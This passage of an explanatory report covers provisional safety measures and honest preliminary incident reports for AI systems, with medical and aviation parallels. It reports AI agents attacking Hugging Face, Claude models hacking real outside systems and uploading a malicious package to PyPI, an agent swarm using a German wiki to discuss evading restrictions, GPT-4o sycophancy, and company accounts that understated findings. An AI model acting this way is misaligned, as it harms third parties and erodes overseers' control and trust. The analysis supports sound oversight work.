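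The initial probability of 5% was already above the 2% threshold, so the restriction was worth having before the first session. About 2,400 sessions without a deletion would have brought the probability below 2%. This is a good argument for releasing a system with tight limits and loosening them as evidence comes in.

### When the measure is costly, weak or permanent

If a measure prevents only a share e of the harm, the threshold rises to C / (e × L). The table compares four measures, assuming the extra deletions would cause 100 units of harm in a month.

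| Measure for one month | Cost | Share of harm prevented | Threshold | Worthwhile at 41%? | Worthwhile at 7%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent asks before deleting | 2 | All | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but users approve half the requests unread | 2 | Half | 4% | Yes | Yes |
| Return to the old version | 20 | All | 20% | Yes | No |
| Withdraw the agent | 60 | All | 60% | No | No |

The company can therefore add the minor restriction right away, since the faulty script makes no difference to it. Whether to bring back the old version does depend on the script, so it is worth reading the six records carefully first.

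Before taking a measure that it cannot undo, the company should compare it with a temporary measure that allows time to confirm the finding. Suppose that withdrawing the agent permanently would cause a loss of 300 units and prevent 1,000 units of harm in the long run if the rate has tripled. Withdrawal is then better than doing nothing if the probability that the rate has tripled is above 30%, and here it is 41%. But it would be better still to restrict the agent for a month, at a loss of 2 units, and withdraw it only if the study confirms the problem. The average loss would then be 2 + 0.41 × 300, or about 125 units instead of 300, assuming that the restriction holds and the study gives the right answer.

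*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) addresses a similar choice with two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats without further tests above the upper one, and orders a test in between. A company can often restrict a system and test it at the same time, so it has less reason to leave people exposed while it waits for a result.

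The threshold also depends on how the company weighs its own losses against its users'. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the threshold by a factor for how heavily the person deciding weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. A patient bears both, but here the company bears the losses from the restriction while its users lose their files. If the company weighs its own losses five times as heavily as theirs, its threshold for the restriction rises from 2% to 10%, and its threshold for a rollback rises from 20% to 100%, so it would never roll back before it was certain.

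### Provisional measures and the data they change

A provisional measure is a reversible restriction that stays in force during an investigation. The company can limit who uses the system, limit what it may do, or roll back to the earlier version.

The first of these is easiest at launch. Staged deployment generally means releasing a model to successively larger groups and evaluating it along the way, as Fortune (2025) explains. If the company lets the new version run 10,000 sessions before it allows a million, a tripled rate will cause about 6 deletions in the first stage, compared with 600 in the full release. But with an alarm set at 6 deletions, the first stage would miss a tripled rate 45% of the time. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, told Fortune that relying on gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful behaviour before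 developers have fully dealt with it. His objection is strongest when one early user can harm many other people. For deleted files, the company could largely address it by starting with volunteers who have backups.

Provisional measures also affect the evidence. If the agent has to ask before deleting, unauthorised deletions will nearly stop whether or not the new version is worse, so a lower count would be weak evidence about the version. A rollback stops new sessions with that version, which ends the confirmation study. The company can avoid both problems by letting the agent delete files as before but keeping every deleted file recoverable for 30 days. Users then lose almost nothing, and the log still records each deletion. No such measure exists for a leaked password, so the company may have to study the unrestricted version in an isolated copy of its systems.

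The company should write down the conditions for lifting a measure before it sees any more data. Otherwise a restriction may stay for years because nobody wants to take the blame for removing it, or be lifted after one quiet week because the sales team is complaining. Suppose the company keeps deleted files recoverable, a measure whose burden is a fiftieth of the expected harm, and starts from its 41% probability that the deletion rate has tripled. If the next 20,000 sessions contain four deletions or fewer, that probability falls below 2% and the measure is no longer justified. A version with an unchanged rate has about a 63% chance of meeting this condition, compared with about 10% for a doubled rate and less than 1% for a tripled rate. If there are five or more deletions, the company keeps the measure and continues the study. It could also set a fixed review date so that someone checks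 the result.

AI developers took several provisional measures in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways the company's earlier evaluations had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of whole sessions, and then restored limited access. For its Astra models, OpenAI kept many training and evaluation jobs paused until the jobs had moved to systems that met a stricter security standard.

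Anthropic also paused some of its cybersecurity tests and training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OODA Loop, a security news site, reports that most of the training had resumed by the time of the announcement, but some high-risk training environments stayed paused until staff had reviewed them by hand or updated the monitoring tools. Someone can check whether a job has moved to a more secure system, but "manual review" is a vaguer condition unless the reviewers know beforehand which findings would keep an environment paused.

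### Two vaccine signals

RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants, went on sale in the United States in August 1998. By July 1999 the national reporting system had received 15 reports of vaccinated infants with intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the bowel folds into another. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* shows that the evidence was weak. Twelve of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose, but CDC expected 14 to 16 cases in that week by chance, based on hospital records and the number of doses.

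There were still reasons for concern. Doctors report only some of the cases they see, so the true number was probably higher. Before licensing, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed the condition, compared with 1 of 4,633 in the control group. The rate was higher in the vaccinated group, though the difference was not statistically significant. At a health provider in northern California, the risk in the week after a dose was 5.7 times that of unvaccinated infants, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 50, but that estimate was based on one vaccinated child. Minnesota had a similar rate of illness in the week after vaccination.

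On 16 July 1999, CDC recommended postponing rotavirus vaccination until November, while acknowledging that the evidence was not conclusive. More data would arrive within months, and the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country. A pause in July therefore reduced protection much less than one in December would have.

Later studies confirmed the suspected link between the rotavirus vaccine and intussusception. *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* (Iskander, Haber and colleagues, 2004) reports that the risk three to seven days after the first dose was 37 times the usual risk in one study and 30 times in another. The vaccine caused about one case for every 5,000 to 11,000 infants vaccinated, and its manufacturer withdrew it in October 1999. By the end of that year, the number of reports had risen from 15 to 112. None involved an infant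 vaccinated after the pause, so publicity probably prompted many doctors to report earlier cases.

The final decision also depended on what the vaccine prevented. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* explains that the authorities thought oral rehydration could prevent most severe complications of rotavirus in the United States, where the disease killed about 20 children a year. Worldwide, it killed about 600,000. A country with many of those deaths could have accepted the same evidence and still reasonably kept the vaccine.

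In January 2023, US regulators faced a signal with stronger statistics and did not change their advice. *COVID-19 mRNA bivalent booster vaccine safety* (Shimabukuro and Klein, 2023) reports that, among people aged 65 and over, the Vaccine Safety Datalink had found 130 ischaemic strokes, which are caused by blocked blood vessels, in the three weeks after Pfizer's updated COVID-19 booster and 92 in the following three weeks. The adjusted ratio was 1.47, with an interval of 1.11 to 1.95. It had been falling from 1.92 but had met the signal criteria for seven weeks.

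They also normally expect 670 to 970 such strokes a year per 100,000 people of that age. A 47% increase over three weeks would therefore mean roughly two extra strokes per 10,000 doses, about as many as RotaShield's extra cases of intussusception. So the size of the possible harm does not explain why the authorities paused one vaccine and kept recommending the other.

One difference was how likely the effect was to be real. The FDA (2023), the US drug regulator, reported no increased risk in two large US databases, Pfizer's own records or reports from other countries. When researchers compared boosted people with people who were eligible but had not had the booster, the ratio was only 1.07 for the first three weeks and 0.76 for the following three. The original comparison may therefore have looked bad because unusually few strokes occurred in the second period.

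The other difference was the harm that stopping could do. The booster was in use during winter, and the FDA cited data showing that it cut hospital admissions for COVID-19 nearly threefold compared with earlier vaccination alone. *Effectiveness of Bivalent mRNA COVID-19 Vaccines in Preventing COVID-19–Related Thromboembolic Events* later found that the booster was 47% effective against blood clots related to COVID-19 in people aged 65 and over, so a pause meant to prevent strokes could also have caused some.

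Later studies mostly supported the decision. *Stroke Risk After COVID-19 Bivalent Vaccination Among US Older Adults* (2024), which covered about 5.4 million vaccinated people, found no significant increase overall. It did find a small increase among people who had a high-dose or adjuvanted flu vaccine on the same day, but for the Pfizer booster this appeared in weeks four to six, not in the period of the original warning. *Ischemic Stroke After Bivalent COVID-19 Vaccination* (Xu, Sy and colleagues, 2024) found a ratio of 0.90 for the first three weeks after Pfizer's booster, but left open a possible risk for people under 65 who had the flu and COVID vaccines together. With so many subgroups, one or two such results could easily be due to chance.

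### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, which can be dangerous for someone in distress.

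Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI launched because of those users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the testers.

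The A/B test gave almost no evidence against the testers' worry. People often like flattery, at least at first, so a sycophantic model is about as likely to get good ratings as a sound one, and perhaps more likely. The other evaluations added little, because OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. One of the training changes had also rewarded the model for users' thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably made the problem worse.

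OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle, so users would probably have lost little by waiting another week. The possible harm was much larger in total, since 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Even a modest probability that the testers had noticed a real problem would have justified a longer trial with volunteers.

This is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates of this kind since May 2024, and it has not said how often testers felt uneasy about one that turned out fine. If they object to every update, their unease doesn't help predict which ones will cause problems. A company can check whether testers' doubts are predictive by recording them before each launch and comparing them with what happens afterwards.

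OpenAI acted quickly once the problem was public. By Sunday 27 April it thought the problem was clear, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It did not wait for a study of new conversations, and it had no good reason to, because a working earlier version was available. It has since promised to block launches over qualitative concerns even when metrics such as A/B tests look good, and plans to try some updates on volunteers first.

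### Precaution and repeated false alarms

People who favour early action point out that users can be harmed while a finding is being confirmed. If the deletion rate has tripled, the 57,000 sessions in the company's study will contain about 23 extra deletions, and the number of users may be growing while the study runs. Waiting is worst when the harm is irreversible or a system can cause a lot of it quickly. OpenAI restarted its tests in July 2026 without knowing why its agents had sought access, and the attack on Hugging Face soon followed.

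Critics of precaution reply that a low threshold guarantees many false alarms. A company that acts on findings that have exactly a 2% chance of being real will be wrong 49 times out of 50. If it tracks many kinds of failure, chance alone will keep producing high counts, and restrictions will accumulate. Users who have to approve hundreds of harmless deletions will stop reading the requests. If the share they read falls from 90% to 30%, the probability needed to justify the same restriction rises from about 2.2% to 6.7%. Returning to an old version of the system also brings back that version's faults.

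Even publishing a signal without acting on it has a downside. Pink Sheet's *Reassuring Safety Inquiry But Botched Comms Leads To Mixed Headlines* blamed the agencies' communication for confused coverage of the booster, although the evidence was mostly reassuring.

The critics are right that one alarm affects how people treat the next, and a company that leaves this out of its calculation will take too many measures. But their argument applies mainly to measures that users notice. Keeping deleted files recoverable doesn't tire users, however often the suspicion behind it turns out to be false. The company can also check whether its probabilities are accurate. Roughly 40% of the suspicions it gave about a 40% chance should later prove correct. If only 5% do, it has been acting too readily, which it can discover only if it keeps a record of each measure after lifting it.

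### Who decides

A company has obvious reasons to judge that its own product can stay in use. Large clinical trials deal with a similar conflict by showing the accumulating results only to a *data monitoring committee* whose members have no stake in the outcome, usually a few doctors and a statistician. A charter written in advance sets out when they will meet and what would lead them to recommend changing or stopping the trial. The sponsor usually makes the final decision.

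An AI company could set up a committee like this for each major release. Its members would need the exposure and incident records for each version, including records of unannounced failures. Its charter would name the most serious kinds of failure, the thresholds for acting and the provisional measures available. METR had no such charter to rely on when it negotiated the scope of its Hugging Face inquiry.

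The medical model would need to be faster for AI. Trial committees often meet every few months, but OpenAI began rolling back the GPT-4o update three days after fully releasing it. An AI committee would need someone on call who could order a reversible measure that causes little disruption for, say, 72 hours while the others looked at the evidence. Releases also continue with no natural end, so members should serve fixed terms that the company cannot cut short after an unwelcome decision. Small firms could share a committee if they trusted it with their logs.

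The company might still overrule the committee, sometimes for good reasons, since members may know little about how losing a tool affects customers. The charter could require the company to publish, within a month, the committee's recommendation and its own reasons for overruling it. Outsiders would then learn about the disagreement while the system was still in use.

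## Writing the first report and correcting it

The coding-agent company now keeps deleted files recoverable for 30 days and has begun counting deletions in new sessions, which will take about three months. Users need to hear about the first six deletions sooner, because some will want to check their backups or tighten the agent's permissions now. The company therefore needs a *preliminary report*, a first account of what it knows so far, which it will update later.

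### What belongs in a first report

The report should open with what happened and what harm it did, in words that people who disagree about the cause could all accept. For example, anyone with the log can check the statement "The agent removed a folder that the user had not asked it to remove", but "The agent ignored the user's wishes" adds an untested claim about what the agent understood.

Next, the company should explain how it noticed the deletions, and whether it counted them at 10,000 sessions because it had planned to or because someone complained.

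The report should give the case definition and the exposure alongside the count. If two denominators are reasonable, such as all sessions and only those in which the agent could delete files, the report can give both. It should also give the number of complaints still under review, because the count could soon rise by up to that number.

The company should then add a sentence stating how many other kinds of failure it was tracking and whether it had singled out deletions before the release.

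Readers also need to know the exact version of the system, its permissions, and which safeguards were on. If the safeguards were off during a test, researchers should say so in the first paragraph, because people will otherwise apply the finding to the product they use.

The first report should list the explanations that are still open, including any that would embarrass the company. The company should describe any tests it has run on them. If it has run none, ranking them by likelihood would only be guesswork.

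Finally, the report should describe any provisional measures and the test that will settle the matter, and give the date when the result is expected. Without a date, a preliminary report can easily go without a follow-up.

### The same six deletions, reported twice

With a few invented details, the company's report might read as follows.

> This is a preliminary report, dated 13 May, which we will update on 12 June. Version 5 of our coding agent deleted files without authorisation in 6 of its first 10,000 sessions, between 1 and 9 May. We call a deletion unauthorised if the user neither asked for it nor approved it. The six sessions came from six accounts; four users restored their files from backups, and two lost work permanently. Version 4 made 400 such deletions in two million sessions, or 2 per 10,000. We made the version 5 count on 9 May, after a sixth user complained. Unauthorised deletion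 is one of 40 kinds of failure we track, and we had not singled it out before the release. At least one of 40 such counts would reach six by chance about half the time, so we do not yet know whether version 5 deletes files more often than version 4. We have read all six logs and are checking two further complaints. In all six sessions, the agent's default permissions let it delete files without asking. The new model, the new default permissions or a change in users' tasks could explain the deletions, but we have not tested any of these explanations. Users let the agent delete files in 4,000 of the 10,000 sessions, twice the share for version 4. Since 12 May, users have had 30 days to recover anything the agent deletes. We are now counting unauthorised deletions in 57,000 new sessions. We will treat 19 or more as confirming an increase, 14 or fewer as good evidence against a doubling, and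 anything in between as inconclusive. We will publish the result by 15 August, whatever it is.

The date follows from the plan, which allows about seven weeks for 57,000 sessions at the current pace and then another 30 days for late complaints.

A company that wanted less attention could write this instead.

> Version 5 of our coding agent has completed 10,000 sessions, and more than 99.9% of them had no unauthorised deletions. We know of isolated cases in which files went missing on settings that allow the agent to delete. Most affected users have recovered their files. We have no evidence that the new model is less safe, and we have already strengthened our protections.

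A lawyer could defend most of this, but a reader would think the company had investigated and found nothing. A journalist with the same facts could mislead readers in the other direction. The table takes phrases from both kinds of account.

| Wording | What it claims | What the company knows |
|---|---|---|
| "More than 99.9% free of unauthorised deletions" | Deletions are rare | True, but the share was 99.98% before and is 99.94% now, which is three times as many deletions |
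| "Isolated cases" | The cases have nothing in common | Nobody has looked for a common cause |
| "On settings that allow the agent to delete" | The settings are to blame | The settings made the deletions possible, but the company hasn't tested whether they made them more frequent |
| "No evidence that the new model is less safe" | Someone made a fair comparison and found no difference | The comparison has only begun, and the six deletions are weak evidence of a difference |
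| "Three times as likely to delete your files" | The increase is real, and its size is known | The increase is unconfirmed, and the 95% interval runs from 1.1 to 6.5 times the old rate |
| "The agent went rogue" | The agent knew it was acting against the user | Nobody has tested this |

### Facts first, causes later: Air India 171

Air-accident investigators have long published early facts separately from conclusions. On 12 June 2025, Air India flight 171 crashed just after take-off from Ahmedabad, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) released a preliminary report a month later. According to Deccan Chronicle's *AAIB Issues Interim Statement On Ahmedabad Plane Crash Probe* (2026), the bureau intended the report only to present facts from the early stages of the investigation, not to assign blame.

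Financial Express' *AI 171 crash anniversary* (2026) reports that seconds after take-off, both engines' fuel control switches moved from RUN to CUTOFF, one second apart, and the engines lost their fuel supply. On the cockpit recording, one pilot asked why the fuel had been cut off, and the other denied having touched the switches. The switches later moved back to RUN, but the aircraft crashed within seconds. The AAIB added that it was "too early to reach any definite conclusions."

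People reached conclusions anyway. The Indian Express' *Air India crash probe still on* (2026) describes two rival theories. One, first reported widely by Western media, is that a pilot moved the switches. The other, which has support among Indian pilots and some safety experts, is that an electrical or systems failure cut off the fuel. Readers can still infer causes when a report leaves them out, and a short summary of a cockpit conversation makes this more likely. But the AAIB could hardly have left out the switches, which are central to the crash.

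It can help to state a fact's limits right beside it. Financial Express explains that the flight recorder shows that a cutoff signal occurred, while the engine control unit's memory might show where the command came from. "The recorder shows a cutoff signal, which does not establish whether anyone moved the switches" would have given readers the same fact without pushing them as much towards one theory. An AI company has the same problem with a sentence like "the agent deleted the folder after the user told it to tidy up". It is accurate, but many readers will take "after" to mean "because".

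The investigation also shows what happens when the next report is late. The international rules (Annex 13) call for a final report within a year if possible, and otherwise for a public statement on each anniversary covering progress and any safety issues. In February 2026, India's Supreme Court gave the AAIB three weeks to finish, but the bureau missed that deadline too, and engine tests were still incomplete in June. The bureau's anniversary statement, quoted in *Final AI171 crash report only after full probe, international review* (Patel, 2026), lists the kinds of evidence investigators had examined but gives no findings and no date for the final report. It also asks the media and the public to refrain from speculation.

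Gajara reports in *AI-171 Crash* that a pilots' body had opposed interim findings because they might cause confusion. That concern is fair when analysis is half-finished, but after a year without news, people were still arguing over the same two theories. An update can reduce speculation without naming a cause if it lists which explanations investigators have tested and which they have yet to test.

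AI companies cannot copy the aviation model completely, because the AAIB investigates aircraft that other organisations build and fly. When a company withholds judgement about its own product, it may be protecting itself as well as the investigation.

### How Anthropic's account changed

Anthropic's reports on its hacking incidents show which parts of a first report tend to last. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. Staff found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model broke into an outside organisation's real systems. Four of the runs affected the same company. The prompts described the tests as simulations without internet access, but a misconfiguration at a testing partner had left the connection open.

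Anthropic reported quickly, publishing its post a week after it began the review on 23 July. It found the three incidents on 24 July and started notifying the organisations on 27 July. In the post, Anthropic gives the number of incidents and the exposure, explains what prompted the search, and promises an update if any details change.

On 9 September, Anthropic (2026) published a longer assessment that changed several parts of the account.

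| | 30 July | 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Three | Four |
| Runs involved | Six | Seven |
| Earliest incident | April 2026 | January 2026 |
| Records searched | 141,006 runs | About 481 million transcripts |
| Explanation | Closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment | An open connection, but also biased reasoning and recklessness in the models |
| The model that stopped its own attack | It stopped on realising that the target was real | It did, but in most reruns it carried on |

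The first search missed the fourth incident because it covered only the runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. The incidents had happened because people were wrong about which test environments were connected, so a search based on the same belief was likely to miss some. Staff found the overlooked transcripts in August, while collecting records for METR.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reports that in that run, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. The model tried to abort the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it from doing so. It tried to give up seven more times. It then found an outside machine, got administrator access with a password stored there, and read one person's personal information.

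Neither search gives a meaningful rate. Six runs in 141,006 is about 4 per 100,000, and seven in 481 million is about 1.5 per 100 million. The rate appears to have fallen nearly 3,000-fold even though the number of incidents rose, because the second search included huge numbers of records unrelated to hacking. A useful denominator would be the number of runs in which Claude had a hacking task and an open connection.

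The most important change was to the stated cause. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise, citing written reasoning in which the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation. In September, it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Meanwhile, its researchers had rerun the models from various points in the transcripts with some of the evidence changed. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. When the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed the incident's tool outputs one at a time to fresh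 copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system.

In the July post, Anthropic also took some comfort from the internal research model, the newest of the three, which had stopped when it realised its target was real. Anthropic warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison, but said the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better. The reruns suggest that the model stopped largely by luck.

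Anthropic could have avoided most of this reversal by describing only what was in the log. It could have written, "The models' reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated, and we have not established whether this explains their actions," which would have been true in July and still be true now. OpenAI had a similar problem when METR's later findings only partly supported its first account of why its agents attacked Hugging Face.

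The September assessment is not final either. Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning and has not yet studied the fourth incident as closely as the others. METR has agreed to conduct an independent investigation of all four, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the incident period.

Readers can also infer too much from a first report. Fortune (2026) accurately described Anthropic as the second major AI lab that month to disclose real-world autonomous hacks. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern", though they do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical. Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's disclosure, so the timing of the second report is not evidence that such incidents were becoming more common.

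### When the suspected AI was not involved

People can also be too quick to blame AI. On 12 November 2026, an outage hit Microsoft's email and office services worldwide. The next day, the US Federal Aviation Administration halted flight departures nationwide because of communication faults in its air traffic control network. International Business Times UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reports that officials found no evidence of AI involvement in either case.

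Microsoft's preliminary report attributes the outage to a defect that had been in the company's network gateway servers since July. A routine switchover sent extra traffic through the servers while about 14% of their capacity was unavailable for an unrelated reason. As servers stopped responding, their traffic moved to the others, until more than 80% were down. Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, was among the services that failed, and a user who saw it fail might have wrongly suspected that Copilot itself was at fault.

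The FAA traced its disruption to excessive traffic on old telecommunications equipment, which was receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. It identified two sites that might be responsible, one of which was getting a new router. The network became more stable after the FAA blocked both. On 14 November the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", while investigators were still looking for the defective equipment.

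Microsoft's denial is stronger than the FAA's because it includes a mechanism that accounts for the outage, while Bedford's statement describes where the investigation stood after one day. But Microsoft said the outage was unrelated to "AI agents", which may not rule out that someone used an AI tool to write the faulty code. A similar ambiguity was central to Amazon's dispute over its outages. Microsoft's statement would be clearer if it gave the company's case definition, for example that no AI agent changed the affected systems and no AI tool wrote the code.

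On the evidence so far, anyone who announced on 13 November that AI had caused both failures was wrong and could have sent engineers looking in the wrong place. A better first statement would have given the time of each failure and the services affected, and said that there was no known link between the failures.

### Legal deadlines for reporting

Several laws require companies to report serious incidents, usually long before they could confirm a cause. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the relevant part of the EU AI Act as it stood on 27 July 2026. A company that provides a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that a causal link is at least reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure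 or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means unlawful harm to people's collective interests across several member states. Article 73 expressly allows an incomplete first report, followed by a complete one.

The deadline runs from when the company learns of the incident, so a company that waited for a study like the one on deletions would miss the deadline by months. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) also advises against waiting to confirm severity. If a company doesn't know after two days whether damage to critical infrastructure is irreversible, it should send an initial report anyway.

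Article 73 also requires a company to inform the authorities before it investigates by altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The draft guidance gives software updates, configuration changes and modified log files as examples of alterations, so a provisional measure could count as one too. The safest course is to save a copy of the system, notify the authorities and then apply the measure, which need not take more than a few hours.

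These rules are not yet in force for most of the systems they will cover. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in regulated products. An ordinary coding agent would probably not count as high-risk in any case.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice that many of these developers have signed sets out the details. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, lists staged reporting deadlines.

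| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. This process comes closest to the preliminary report described here, because it is designed for an incomplete first report and sets dates for improving it. The firm would also expect the official template to have a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Without one, an official who reads a first report months later may mistake it for the final one.

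California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority. Developers can amend their reports if they learn more. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Most investigations can't find a cause in 72 hours, so first reports will usually not include one. Both laws address catastrophic risks, and six deleted folders would fall far below their thresholds.

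Software makers may also have reporting duties that aren't specific to AI. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected devices and software to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities. Mondaq's *Connected Devices And Software* (2026) describes three stages: an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report later.

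### OpenAI and the German wiki

OpenAI's handling of what it calls the "wiki incident" shows how much these rules leave to a company's judgement. In the spring of 2026, a swarm of its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki during a web research task and used it as a message board. The Nightingale Collective, which reported the activity on 4 September, found about 18,000 posts in which agents shared answers and discussed ways around their restrictions. OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. Its officials had known for weeks, and according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, the company chose not to disclose it until Reuters made it public.

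On 7 September, the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about the wiki. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a post for a training firm, Hennis (2026) points out that the Commission did not say when the report arrived or which article it came under. So outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed promptly or only after the story broke.

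It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to file a report. Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, reads the AI Act as limiting serious incidents to those involving death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Posts on an abandoned wiki hardly meet any of these conditions, though no regulator has ruled on his interpretation. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, sees a similar gap, arguing that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

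The code of practice makes it easier to report a doubtful case. Its signatories, including OpenAI, recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Under the code, developers should also consider near misses when they reassess risks. Hennis notes that the Act itself does not include this category.

OpenAI said it had stayed silent because neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment that does not look like a traditional security incident, and it promised a framework within weeks. That reason has some force, but OpenAI didn't need a standard to publish a few facts. It could have named the sites, the dates and the measures it had taken, and left open why the agents had gathered there. The sites' owners could then have checked for damage, and other developers could have searched for similar posts. Anthropic's first account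 contained a serious error about the cause, but within days of the discovery Anthropic had contacted the organisations it had hacked. An incomplete report on time is usually more useful to people who have to protect their own systems than a complete one months later.

### Whether careful wording protects companies

One could object that this caution benefits companies. A company that wanted the public to lose interest in a finding would also describe it as "preliminary" or "unconfirmed" and say it had "no known cause". Few people are still paying attention when the final report comes out.

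The three main changes between Anthropic's July and September accounts give this suspicion some support, because all of them were unfavourable to the company: there was one more incident, the cause was more troubling, and a stop that had seemed reassuring turned out to be mostly luck. If honest mistakes were equally likely to go either way, there would be a one in four chance of all three going in the same direction, so this result is not very surprising, but the pattern is worth watching. A company could publish a count of how many of its corrections made the news better and how many made it worse. If nearly all of them made it worse, its first reports are too optimistic.

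METR found a similar tendency when it reviewed Anthropic's account of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR had access to a private version of the company's August risk report and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could also redact non-public information from the review. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) notes that this work is separate from METR's investigation of the hacking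 incidents. It is therefore not direct evidence about incident reports, but it does show that a company's public account can favour the company in ways that only someone with inside access can detect.

The objection is a good argument against one-sided caution. Anthropic's mistake in July was to be too confident about an explanation that favoured it, and more caution would have made the post less comfortable for the company. The misleading report on the six deletions makes the same mistake, since "isolated" and "no evidence" are its least supported claims. A company should require evidence as strong for denying an increase as for admitting one.

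The company should state the harm first and without hedging, because two users lost their work whether or not the deletion rate has risen. If it writes "we found no evidence", it should describe how it searched. "We found no other affected users" means little if the company only waited for complaints, rather than checking the logs of every session in which the agent deleted something. The report should also give a date for the next one, because a company that misses that date has to explain why.

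Rules about wording can't help when a company publishes nothing, as when OpenAI was silent about the wiki for weeks. In such cases, outsiders have to rely on legal duties, on investigators with access, and on people who find the traces themselves, as the Nightingale Collective did.

### Keeping corrections and open signals visible

The coding-agent company will probably have to correct its report. Suppose it discovers a week later that three of the six accounts belong to one customer, who ran the same faulty script on each. A visible correction would take only a few lines. If the company instead quietly changed "six accounts" to "four customers", readers who had seen the first version would not know that the evidence had weakened.

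> *Corrected 20 May.* We reported that the six deletions came from six accounts. Three of those accounts belong to one customer, who ran the same faulty script on each, so there were four independent events. At version 4's rate, four or more events would occur in a single planned count about 14% of the time, compared with 1.7% for six or more. The deletions happened as described, and our study of new sessions continues unchanged.

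The notice gives the old statement, the new one, the reason for the change and its effect on the conclusion. It should appear at the top of the report, because many people will arrive from an old link and read only the first paragraph. The company should also send it to the affected users, to any regulator that received the original and to journalists who quoted it. It should go to public incident databases too, since researchers may otherwise keep counting six events for years.

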